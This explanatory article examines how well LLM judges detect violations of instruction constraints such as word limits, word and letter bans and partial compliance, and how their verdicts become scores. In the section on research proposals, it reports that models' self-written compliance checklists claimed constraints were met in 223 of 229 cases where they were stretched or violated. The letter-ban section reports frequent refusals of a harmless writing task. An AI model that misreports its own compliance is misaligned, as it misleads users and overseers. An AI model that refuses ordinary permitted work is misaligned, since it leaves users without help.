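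Removing the ambiguous pairs was sensible because the benchmark needs a defensible answer key. The benchmark's results show how well judges detect violations and how well they rank two responses when one meets more constraints than the other. They don't show whether judges rank a narrow miss above a wide one, as they would if they penalized misses in proportion to their size.

The pooled figures may also differ from results for word limits alone, because judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on style or role-play constraints. But responses from stronger models were harder to rank, probably because those responses differ less from one another.

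### A third verdict for partial satisfaction

Yes-or-no labels can't record partial compliance, so Lee and colleagues added a "partial" label. Their benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 constraints, which people labelled "yes" (555), "no" (65) or "partial" (33). A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the responses, because stronger models tend to satisfy nearly every constraint and leave few faults for a judge to find.

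Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges, four of them with reasoning both off and on, for a total of eleven settings. In the table, accuracy is the share of the 653 verdicts that match the human label. The last column gives the share of constraints on which the judge changed its verdict at least once over five identical runs. The first row shows a hypothetical judge that always answers yes.

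| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | – | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 0.836 | 0.569 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% |
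| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0.821 | 0.607 | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% |

Since 555 of the 653 constraints are satisfied, always answering yes gives an accuracy of 0.850. Only three of the eleven settings beat that, and the most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so by just five verdicts.

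Macro-F1 corrects for this. It calculates F1 separately for "yes", "no" and "partial" and averages the three scores, so the 33 partial cases count as much as the 555 satisfied ones. The imaginary judge scores 0.92 on "yes" and 0 on the other two labels, for an average of 0.31. Every real judge did better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning came first with 0.637. Qwen3.5-4B is among the most accurate judges in the table but has one of the lowest macro-F1 scores, because it is weak on the rarer labels.

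Judges did best on "yes", worse on "no" and much worse on "partial". When people had labelled a constraint "partial", most judges called it "yes" more often than "partial". If a user asks for the recommended length of stay at each of five destinations and the response gives it for only four, such a judge may well mark the constraint "yes".

Judges can also be too harsh. GPT-5.2 without reasoning made about 147 errors, but only 98 constraints were labeled "no" or "partial", so at least 49 of its errors were satisfied constraints that it marked down. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a satisfaction rate can look plausible even when individual verdicts are wrong.

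A "partial" label differs from a near miss. The judge's prompt reserves "partial" for cases with clear evidence that the response satisfies part of a constraint, which suits requirements with several parts, like the five destinations. The label's meaning is much less clear when a response has 101 words and the limit is 100. A judge could choose "partial" because the response almost complies, or "no" because the limit is a single condition and the response fails it.

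The labels contain little information about the size of a violation, even when the correct label is clear. The two sentences about the pond and the fox contain four uses of the banned letter "e". Lee and colleagues also include a reworded version, in which "glows on a still pond" becomes "shimmers on a tranquil pond". This adds a fifth "e", but the correct label is still "no". A judge can label both versions correctly without detecting that one is slightly worse. Developers also choose how to convert "partial" into a number, but that conversion can't recover a difference the labels didn't record.

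### One question at a time

A judge can check the whole list of constraints in one call or check each item in a separate call. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *RubricEval*. They measured yes-or-no verdicts by balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on satisfied constraints with its accuracy on violated ones, so guessing or always answering yes gives 50 percent. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2 percent when it checked items separately and 70.4 percent when it checked them together. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4 and 69.9 percent.

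The way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark probably exaggerates this gain. Four judges, including GPT-4.1, first answered whole checklists, and the researchers kept only the items on which the judges disagreed. The judges then answered those items one at a time. If all four now agreed, their answer became the correct label and the item joined the "easy" set. GPT-4.1's one-at-a-time answers therefore helped set the labels it was later graded against. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, settled the remaining items, which form the "hard" set. On that set the gain was smaller, about 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen2.5-32B.

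Separate calls also use more compute, because an instruction with ten constraints needs ten calls. *IF-RewardBench* had its judges answer the whole checklist in one call, partly for this reason and partly because earlier evidence it cites suggests that a single call works better for reasoning models. Pan and colleagues' comparison used two models without built-in reasoning, so it does not show which approach works better for the reasoning models that now do much of the judging.

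The benchmark contains 3,486 verdicts, 1,452 of them in the hard set. Balanced accuracy on the hard set was 56.0 percent for GPT-4o, 72.3 percent for GPT-5.1, 83.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.8 percent for o3. The top score for o3 means little because o3 helped write the answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55.7 percent is also hard to interpret because it was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the hard set. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro had neither role, so the 27-point gap between them is better evidence that judges differ greatly on difficult items.

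Published scores can depend on which judge is used and how it is prompted. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B. When the judges answered whole checklists without reasoning, the responses satisfied 80 percent of the constraints according to GPT-4o and 55 percent according to GPT-5.1. When the judges answered each question separately and with reasoning, the three figures ranged from 62 to 74 percent, so a developer could still raise a model's score by 12 points by choosing a different judge.

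Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a verdict may be wrong. On 506 verdicts that people had also labelled, the four original judges were right 96.6 percent of the time when they were unanimous. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5 percent of the time. But the hard set probably leaves out many of the most doubtful cases, since Pan and colleagues discarded every item on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed.

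### When the same judge changes its mind

A judge can also give different verdicts when asked the same question more than once. Lee and colleagues asked each judge the same question five times, with the usual randomness in its output switched on. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 2.9 percent of constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B did so on 35.4 percent.

Small differences between runs add up over a checklist. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, any two runs disagreed on 7.4 percent of constraints. If these disagreements were independent, two gradings of the same response against five constraints would differ on at least one constraint about a third of the time. With yes-or-no verdicts, one changed verdict moves the average by 0.2, as much as breaking a constraint does.

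Lee and colleagues then turned off the randomness and tested changes that should not affect the verdicts. Reordering the constraints, formatting them differently or moving sections of the prompt changed between 2.9 and 10.5 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge. Paraphrasing the response or rearranging its parts, while keeping the correct labels the same, changed between 3.6 and 7.5 percent. When a change affected whether a verdict was correct, it fixed an error about as often as it introduced one.

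Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but its effect on stability varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly more stable over repeated runs, while the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts that changed between runs rose from 2.9 to 14.1 percent. A judge that reasons differently each time may reach different conclusions about borderline constraints, though Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

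Taking a majority vote over several runs helps some judges. In *IF-RewardBench*, five votes raised GLM-4.6's rank correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, and further votes added nothing. Qwen3-32B improved only from 0.285 to 0.296. Voting can remove random errors, but if a judge misses the same violation on most runs, the majority will miss it too.

Judges can also repeat the same verdict while giving different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four older judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the same texts up to 90 times with randomness turned off. Repeated verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time on average. But when the judges checked a word limit, the word counts they gave as their reason usually differed between runs. The most common count appeared in an average of only 19 percent of runs in one task and 30 percent in another.

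A small counting error doesn't change a judge's verdict when a text is far below its limit. If the limit is 200 words and the text has 150, a judge that counts 140 on one run and 160 on the next will correctly pass it both times. If the text has 201 words, an error of one word can make the judge pass it wrongly. Consistent verdicts on ordinary texts are therefore weak evidence of how a judge will treat near misses.

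### Violations that people find and judges pass

In Kruthof's study of research proposals, people marked 12.6 percent of constraints as stretched or violated, while the LLM judge marked 5.3 percent. Each of the study's 38 research briefs set five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget cap or a minimum sample size. In one condition, the user kept pressing the model with requests like "Make it more novel".

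The judge's leniency also hid part of the effect the study was designed to measure. On a scale from 0 to 4, people rated adherence 1.11 points lower under pressure than in proposals written in a single turn. On the same 67 proposals, the judge found a drop of only 0.42 points. It seems to have missed a larger share of the violations in proposals that had more of them.

Each model ended its proposal with a checklist of its own compliance, which the judge saw and the human raters did not. These checklists were unreliable. In 229 cases, a checklist included a constraint that the judge had found stretched or violated. The model described the constraint as met in 223 of those cases and flagged a problem in none. Such claims may have led the judge to pass other violations, which would account for some of the gap.

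### Are the labels themselves in dispute?

One objection is that these studies count it as an error when a judge disagrees with human labels, even though people disagree about those labels too. Zhou and Shbita (2026) argue in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that the line between success and failure in complex instruction following is often very subjective. If so, a judge's "yes" where an annotator wrote "partial" may reflect a more lenient reading of the instruction.

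In one part of Kruthof's study, three people read the same 55 proposals and counted 31, 46 and 86 violations. The LLM judge's scores also depended on the wording of its prompt. With the ordinary prompt, 91 percent of the non-compliant proposals written under pressure received a 3, meaning that they stretched a constraint but violated none. With a sceptical prompt, which Kruthof tried on five of the seven models, 87 percent scored below 3, meaning at least one clear violation.

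Lee and colleagues acknowledge that "partial" is hard to separate from "yes" and "no" in borderline cases. Their agreement score is almost no evidence of whether people agree on that label. They report strong agreement between annotators overall, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the annotators shared only a tenth of the instructions. If these were typical, they contained about 65 constraints, of which only about three were "partial".

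The objection is weaker against the finding that judges miss violations. Kruthof's two percentages combine "stretched" with "violated", so a dispute over where one ends and the other begins cannot explain the gap. The judge also passed most of the constraints that people marked as outright violations, so the disagreements were not limited to mild cases. The constraint labels in *IF-RewardBench* have no middle category, and its judges still found violations less reliably than people did. The human F1 of 0.744 is a fairer standard there than a perfect 1. Gemini 3 Pro comes close to it, but many open models fall far below.

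It therefore seems safe to say that many judges miss violations that people catch. We can't say exactly how often judges give too much credit for partly meeting a constraint, because the estimate rests on 33 examples of a label that people may apply differently.

People also disagree much less about explicit constraints. Once they agree how to count words, whether a text exceeds 100 words is a matter of fact. They may still disagree about whether to label a 101-word text "partial" or "no", but an annotator can avoid that choice by recording that the text is one word over.

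## Length limits, counts and forbidden words

A program can count the words in a response, but an LLM judge without tools has to work out the length by reading. Word bans seem easier to check because the banned word appears in the text, but a judge still has to decide whether "delayed" breaks a ban on "delay".

### Why 200 words are easier to catch than 101

A language model receives text as tokens, which are pieces such as a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The tokens don't come with a word count, so a judge has to work out any count internally or in its written reasoning.

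Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, tracks the number of characters in the current line so that it can break lines at a fixed width. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total with a family of internal features. The paper compares these features to place cells, neurons that each respond when an animal is in a particular spot. Some character sequences can cause the model to miscount. The study covered characters in a line rather than words in a response, but a similar signal would give a judge a fair idea of a response's length without an exact count.

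A simple model shows how errors in estimating length affect a judge's verdicts. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 words. Under a 100-word limit, a strict judge reports a violation whenever its estimate exceeds 100, while a cautious judge reports one only when its estimate exceeds 110.

| Words in response | Strict judge reports a violation | Cautious judge reports a violation |
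|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 16% |
| 101 | 54% | 18% |
| 105 | 69% | 31% |
| 120 | 98% | 84% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Both judges reject the 200-word response, but neither can tell 101 words from 100. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The strict judge wrongly rejects half of the responses with exactly 100 words, and the cautious judge wrongly passes 82 percent of those with 101.

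### How far off the estimates are

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters misjudged the length of their own summaries by more when the summaries were longer, whether they estimated tokens, words or sentences. Each model wrote summaries with targets of 100 to 400 tokens, then reread them and estimated their length. Lack of information about length seems to be a large part of the problem. When a program inserted the running word count after each sentence, Qwen3-8B missed its word targets by an average of 21 words, down from 61.

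Models get exact counts wrong on much shorter texts. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tested eleven models on counting the words in sentences of one to ten words. Every model was right at least 95 percent of the time for one or two words, but average accuracy at ten words was below 20 percent. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark that includes counting tasks, used different models and prompts and found accuracy above 60 percent for sentences under 10 words and below 20 percent for sentences of more than 75 words.

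*From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) separates errors in judging what counts as a unit from errors in keeping track of the total. Models made much smaller errors when they counted through the text in short intervals than when they stated a total at once. A judge that numbers each word in its reasoning might therefore notice that a 101-word response exceeds a 100-word limit, but it would have to write out the whole response to do so.

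Newer models also count better. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted the items in lists of up to 20. The 2-billion-parameter model was right 78 percent of the time, the 4-billion model 96 percent and the 9-billion model 100 percent. But counting 20 separate items is easier than counting the words in a 101-word paragraph.

Some counting errors seem to arise only when the model states its answer. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 32B. The probe recovered the right length for at least 85 percent of lists at every length tested except 12 items, where the figure was 75 percent. Yet at some odd lengths, the model's own answers were right at most 25 percent of the time. Better prompts or training might make such a model's count usable.

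The strongest models may already be able to count the words in a typical chat answer. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of constraint and checked every result with programs. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 98.4 percent of prompts with a single constraint, some of which required an exact word count between 40 and 60. Writing to a length is a different task from judging someone else's text, but this result is a reason not to assume that the low figures from 2025 still apply to the best judges.

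### Testing a judge at the limit

There seems to be no published test in which LLM judges grade equally good texts that exceed a limit by one word, a few words and 20 percent. In the closest study, *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025), models had to explain scientific and other concepts in exactly 35 words. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored each response for compliance. The rubric gave 10 points for exactly 35 words, 8 or 9 for a miss of one to three words, 6 or 7 for four to seven, 4 or 5 for eight to fifteen, and 3 or less for anything worse.

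The three judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90, but Baxi first reduced the scores to two classes, split at 0.7 of the maximum. A response of 35 words and one of 37 should both fall in the upper class, so the judges could agree perfectly without being able to tell them apart. The judges could also agree on wrong scores, since they may make the same counting error.

A better test would keep the text fixed and move the limit. Jiang and colleagues used this method to study revision, giving models the same draft with different target lengths. For a judge, one could take a 120-word text and ask whether it satisfies each of these limits:

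| Limit in the prompt | Violation size | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words | 0 | Satisfied |
| At most 120 words | 0 | Satisfied |
| At most 119 words | 1 | Violated |
| At most 115 words | 5 | Violated |
| At most 100 words | 20 (20% over) | Violated |

The writing is identical in every row, so its quality can't explain a difference in the verdicts. The two compliant rows measure false alarms. Without those rows, a judge that fails everything would look perfect. Repeating the test with texts of 30 and 500 words would show whether detection depends on the number of extra words or on their share of the text. The test should also vary the length stated in the constraint, using many different values, because a judge may read "100 words" loosely and "119 words" strictly. The same design works for a reward model, with the score in place of the verdict.

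Planted faults have exposed weak judges in other tasks. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, first screened its questions with three judges and kept only those that all three approved. Two of the judges approved 99 and 92 percent of the questions, while the third approved 36 percent, so the third made nearly all the decisions. The paper then tested ten candidate judges on questions with deliberate defects, such as a wrong answer key, and replaced the panel. Responses one word over a limit would test judges of length in the same way.

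A judge doesn't have to count if a program supplies the number. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), the judge receives a figure such as "424 words" and only has to compare it with the limit. The verdict's accuracy then depends on the program's counting rule.

### Eleven words or fourteen

Suppose a shop asks for a notice of at most 11 words, and a model writes the heading "Hours" followed by this text:

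> The shop doesn't open on Sundays. Same-day orders close at noon.

Whether the notice complies depends on how one treats the heading, the contraction and the hyphen.

| Counting rule | Words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces, leave out the heading | 11 | Satisfied |
| As above, but "same-day" is two words | 12 | One over |
| As above, but "doesn't" is two words | 12 | One over |
| As above, but include the heading | 12 | One over |
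| Include the heading and split both "same-day" and "doesn't" | 14 | Three over |

Each rule in the three middle rows differs from the first row's rule in one way. A judge that reports a one-word violation may therefore have counted correctly but used a different rule from the answer key. A 25-word notice would be too long under all five rules.

Researchers count words by different rules. Vasileva's prompt defines a word as anything between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" and "don't" each count as one. Xiao and colleagues count with NLTK, a software library whose standard word splitter divides "doesn't" into "does" and "n't" and treats punctuation marks as separate items unless a developer removes them. The judge prompt in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) leaves out titles and subheadings when the instruction exempts them, and it treats even a minor violation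 as a failure, which is fair only if the writer knew the same rule.

Headings can also inflate word counts when a model marks them with a hash symbol, as many chat models do. A program that splits text at spaces counts the symbol as a word, so a one-word heading adds two to the total. To avoid such errors, Vasileva's program removes heading marks before it checks most constraints.

Sentence counts have the same weakness. A simple program treats the full stop in "1." as the end of a sentence, so a numbered list can double the count. Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck small samples of responses that had narrowly failed, then checked by hand every case where its result differed from the program's. In the samples for constraints on the order or length of sentences, 33 to 59 percent of the failures were false, because the program had counted tables, bullet lists and code as sentences. Vasileva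 corrected this error before the final analysis.

A fair test of near misses should state its counting rule in the prompt, or use texts without headings, hyphens or contractions so that the common rules all give the same count.

### From the word to the idea

A response can come close to breaking a ban on a word, although there is no unit for measuring how close, as there is when counting words over a length limit. Suppose a railway company tells a model not to use the word "delay" in a message to passengers. The model could use the exact word, an inflected form such as "delayed", a synonym or a paraphrase.

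| Step | Example | Ban on the exact word | Ban on the word and its forms | Ban on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word | "There is a delay on this line." | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Inflected form | "Your train is delayed." | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Synonym | "Your train is running late." | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Paraphrase | "The 9:10 train will leave at 9:40." | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |

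If a prompt bans the word "delay", inflected forms such as "delayed" are the hardest to label, because people who say "don't use the word" rarely explain whether they mean its other forms too. A response can also break the ban without discussing late trains, as in "Book without delay".

A search for the whole word "delay" perfectly enforces a ban on that word alone. If the ban covers the topic, the search tends to pass synonyms and paraphrases, so it misses three of the four messages about late trains. It also wrongly flags "Book without delay". An LLM judge that reads for meaning can recognise all four messages, but it tends to fail synonyms and paraphrases that the instruction allows. For example, it may flag "running late" when only the word "delay" is banned.

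This second error appears in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), in which models answered questions about imaginary worlds with different laws of physics. The rules banned certain terms, and two judges checked for them. In one world, an OpenAI judge began to match words by meaning instead of spelling. It sometimes quoted a banned word that the response didn't contain, and more often flagged a word that was in the response but not on the list. People reviewed 18 of its verdicts on which the two judges had disagreed and found 16 faulty in one of these ways.

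Those 18 were disputed cases, so 16 in 18 is not the judge's overall error rate. The problem was also rare in two other worlds, which had 8 and 11 banned words, compared with more than 20 in this one. A simple program could catch both errors by checking that the word the judge quotes is in the response and on the list.

Judges can also be too literal about a rule that concerns meaning. *CompliBench* (2026) tests whether judges notice when a customer service agent breaks company guidelines in healthcare, insurance and airline conversations. Some judges demanded exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. On turns that did break a guideline, they were often too lenient, accepting behaviour that only resembled what the guideline required. Asking a judge to be stricter would correct this leniency but make the demand for exact wording worse.

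### What the Taboo players did

The Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues measures the first two steps separately. It counts a description as an exact violation if it contains a listed word, and as a morphological violation if it contains no listed word but does contain one with the same root. The table compares two sets of descriptions of the 194 Italian cards, one written with no ban and one written under a prompt that banned the listed words and their relatives.

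| Model | Exact, no ban | Exact, with ban | Same root only, no ban | Same root only, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 2.6% | 12.3% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | 55.2% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on | 45.9% | 1.0% | 17.5% | 0.5% |

In the two settings without reasoning, the ban reduced use of the listed words much more than use of related forms. Without the ban, Gemma used a listed word about four times as often as it used only a related form, but under the ban related forms were more common. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b broke the rule too rarely to show a pattern. The study's text describes that model's remaining violations as related forms only, but the percentages in the results table correspond to two descriptions with a listed word and one with a related form.

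People made the same kind of slip. When eight volunteers described cards aloud without preparation, 97.4 percent of their 39 descriptions avoided every listed word, but only 82.1 percent also avoided words with the same root. When they wrote descriptions and had time to think, the figures were 100 and 97.5 percent. Raters who compare chat answers will probably overlook shared roots too, since unprepared speakers did so even in a game about avoiding them.

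A string match that searches more broadly for related forms catches more violations but also flags permitted words. One method that Candussio and colleagues tried blocks any token that shares a beginning with the root of a forbidden word. On a card that forbids the phrase "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation, it blocked 2,171 tokens, because "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") counted as forbidden words. The blocked tokens included the start of "larghezza" ("width"). The errors of a string match therefore depend on how broadly the developer sets it, whereas a judge does not mistake "larghezza" for a forbidden word.

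### Answers that break the rule by restating it

A ban on a letter produces disputed cases even though it raises no question about synonyms. Vasileva told models not to use a certain letter anywhere in the response, with no exceptions, and sorted the 5,267 failures into four kinds.

| What happened | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself contained the letter | 4,022 | 76.4% |
| The model refused, and its explanation contained the letter | 989 | 18.8% |
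| The model restated the rule and so used the letter | 210 | 4.0% |
| The program mishandled upper and lower case | 46 | 0.9% |

In one example of a restated rule, a model wrote an essay without the letter "j" and then added, "Note: I wrote this without using the letter 'j' anywhere." The number of such cases found depends on the search method. An early classifier found 8 and a broader one found 114, while the final table lists 210.

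Models differ greatly in how they fail. GPT-5.2 refused in 443 of its 493 failures, while Llama 3.1 405B refused in none of its 511. Claude Opus 4.7 restated the rule in 46 of its 146 failures.

A checker gives all four kinds the same failing verdict, though they affect the user very differently. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, while an essay followed by an unnecessary note is nearly perfect because the user can delete it. Even the 4,022 genuine failures seem to be mostly near misses. Models fully obeyed the letter ban only about half the time, but their average score for partial compliance was close to 100 percent, which suggests that a typical failure contained very few forbidden letters.

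The dispute over the note about "j" is about what "the response" covers. The note breaks the rule if the phrase covers everything the model wrote, but not if it covers only the essay. Vasileva found many such notes in an earlier version of the benchmark, and the later version scores only the text a model places between answer tags.

### The letter and the spirit of a rule

A judge can also pass a bad response by following its guidelines exactly. For example, the guidelines might say to fail a response that makes false claims about a certain drug. If a user asks about that drug and the response discusses a different one by mistake, the judge may detect that the response doesn't answer the question and still pass it, because it contains no claims about the drug in the guidelines.

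A literal reading makes the judge too lenient here, but too harsh with the note about the letter "j". A developer therefore can't assume that literal judges always undercount failures, and can't correct their results by a fixed amount.

Many grading prompts favour the literal reading. The judge in the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues must answer no if it is uncertain or if a yes would require interpretation, and must support each yes with a quotation. The quotation requirement is sensible when a story must mention a red door, but it suits length limits and word bans badly, because no short quotation can prove that a response has fewer than 100 words or that a word is absent. For a ban, requiring the judge to quote any violation it reports makes more sense.

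A longer guideline can fix the drug example, but the next unexpected response may expose another gap. A more general remedy is to ask the judge separately whether the response breaks the stated rule and whether it does what the user asked for. The essay with the note would get a yes to both, and the answer about the wrong drug would get a no to both. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each question, but they could at least see which kind of failure had occurred.

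## Whether the penalty grows with the size of the violation

Many scoring methods discard the size of a violation when they convert it into a score. A judge may detect that one response is a single word over a limit and another is 200 words over, but still deduct the same amount from both.

### From verdict to score

When a score is the average of five yes-or-no verdicts, breaking a 100-word limit lowers the score by 0.2, whether the response has 101 words or 300. Giving the word limit more weight increases the penalty equally for both responses. If it counts for half the score, both lose 0.5.

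With *n* equally weighted constraints, failing one lowers the score by 1/*n*, so the penalty depends on how many other constraints there are. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes training a small model on tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each, where the reward is the fraction of criteria that GPT-5-mini judges to be met. Exceeding a word limit by one word would lower the reward by 0.1 on a task with ten criteria and by 0.025 on a task with forty. The paper's general formula also allows penalty criteria, which lower the reward when a response breaks them. A developer could use one to penalize large violations more than near misses, by requiring at most 100 words and adding a penalty for exceeding 150. A 101-word response would then fail one criterion, and any response over 150 words would fail two, whether it had 151 words or 300.

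Some grading prompts allow only a pass or a fail. The judge prompt in *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) requires a "no" for even minor inaccuracies. In its example, every sentence of a text must use the second person, and one exception is enough to fail. A twenty-sentence text with one exception therefore gets the same verdict as one with twenty. The length prompt in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* uses a score out of 5 but allows only 0 or 5.

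Adding a "partial" verdict gives the penalty one intermediate step. If "yes" scores 1, "partial" 0.5 and "no" 0, the 300-word response still loses 0.2, while the 101-word response loses 0.1 if the judge calls it "partial". It loses nothing if the judge answers "yes", as many judges do when a constraint is partly met. The judge may also call a 110-word response "partial", and it would then lose the same 0.1 as the 101-word response.

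Missed violations lower the average penalty further. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required elements. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge marked 10.4 percent of the missing elements as present and only 0.1 percent of the present elements as missing. Each missing element should have lowered the score by 0.1, but the average reduction was about 0.09 because the judge deducted the full 0.1 for the missing elements it caught and nothing for those it overlooked.

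For the same reason, the average penalty over many runs can rise with the size of a violation even when each verdict is yes or no. The cautious judge from the earlier illustration fails long overruns far more often than short ones. With five constraints, it would deduct on average about 0.04 from a 101-word response, 0.17 from a 120-word one and 0.20 from a 200-word one. These averages measure how easily the judge notices an overrun, even though they look roughly proportionate to its size.

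### When the reward is a probability

Instead of running a judge many times, a developer can read off the probability that the model assigns to each verdict. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, trained a reward model to do this for constraints that they did not check by rule. The model produces one number for "satisfied", *z*₁, and one for "not satisfied", *z*₀, and the reward is:

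R = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁))

The reward is 0.5 if the two numbers are equal and about 0.6 if *z*₁ is higher by 0.4. Ren and colleagues average these values with the results of rule checks, which are always 0 or 1. A response that passes four rule checks and gets 0.6 on a fifth constraint scores 4.6/5, or 0.92.

Every training example is labeled 1 or 0, and the loss is lowest when the model's output equals the share of similar examples labeled 1. A score of 0.6 therefore means that about six in ten responses like this one satisfied the constraint, according to the labels. The score reflects uncertainty about whether the response complies. It does not mean that the response is "60 percent compliant", and it does not measure the size of any violation.

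A judge's probability of compliance estimates how likely it is that a response follows a rule, not how large the violation is. Suppose a prompt asks for ten sentences of advice, each in the second person. If four of the sentences are plainly in the third person, the response breaks the rule in 40 percent of its sentences, but its probability of compliance should be close to 0 because the violation is certain. Another response uses "you" in nine sentences, and the tenth is "Close the valve." If the judge is unsure whether a command counts as second person, it may give 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is the probability that the response breaks the rule at all, and if it does, it breaks it in only one sentence out of ten.

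Doubt can also vary with the size of the violation, which makes the two easy to confuse. Suppose a judge's length estimates have a standard deviation of 10 words, it has no other information about length, and its estimate is right each time. The table compares the probability it assigns to a response meeting a 100-word limit with the probability assigned by a judge that counts exactly.

| Words in response | Probability, rough estimate | Probability, exact count |
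|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 200 | nearly 0 | 0 |

The rough judge's reward falls gradually as the response gets longer, so it seems to measure the size of the violation. However, a response that complies also loses half its reward. If the judge learns to count accurately, the gradual decline becomes a step function, so a developer who wants a graded penalty shouldn't rely on the judge's counting errors to produce it.

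The training examples may lead the reward model to score near misses too highly. Ren and colleagues automatically labelled responses as satisfying a constraint if they were written with it in the prompt, and as failing if they were written without it. One of their example constraints is a maximum of 25 words. Responses written without that limit will usually run far past it, so the training data probably contained few 26-word texts with the label 0. The model's score for such a text depends on how it generalises from compliant texts and very long ones.

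The method did help to rank responses by how many constraints they met. On sets of responses that met between one and five constraints, the reward model's rank correlation with human rankings was 0.612, compared with 0.488 for a model of the same size with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. That comparison varied how many constraints the responses missed but did not control for how far they missed each one.

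In practice, probabilities may provide few intermediate scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked LLM judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as its score. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, and the scores tracked graded ratings poorly.

### Overall scores crowd together

Instead of using the checklist, many developers ask the judge for one overall score, often from 1 to 10. Judges use little of that scale, though it seems to leave room for a small deduction. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 open models rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had already preferred one response in each pair. The preferred responses usually scored above 8 out of 10, and the others scored only slightly lower, averaging between 7 and 8 with some judges.

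Ties were common as a result. Girrbach and colleagues report how often each judge scored the preferred response higher than the other response, and how often it scored the preferred response at least as high. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties.

| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
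| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale reduced ties, but this helped only if the judge could tell the responses apart. For Llama, correct orderings rose by 11 points and incorrect ones by 4. For InternLM, both rose by almost the same amount, so it broke ties little better than chance.

Rounding to whole-number scores can erase a small deduction or enlarge it to a full point. Suppose a judge in effect values a 100-word response at 8.8 and a 101-word version at 8.7. Both round to 9, so the extra word has no effect on the score. If the values are 8.55 and 8.45, the scores are 9 and 8, and the extra word lowers the score by a full point. A deduction of 0.1 crosses a rounding boundary about one time in ten, so the average penalty is right, but almost every individual penalty is either zero or ten times too large. Random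 variation can hide even a one-point difference. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated each rating ten times, the most consistent judges gave their most common answer in only 70 to 80 percent of runs.

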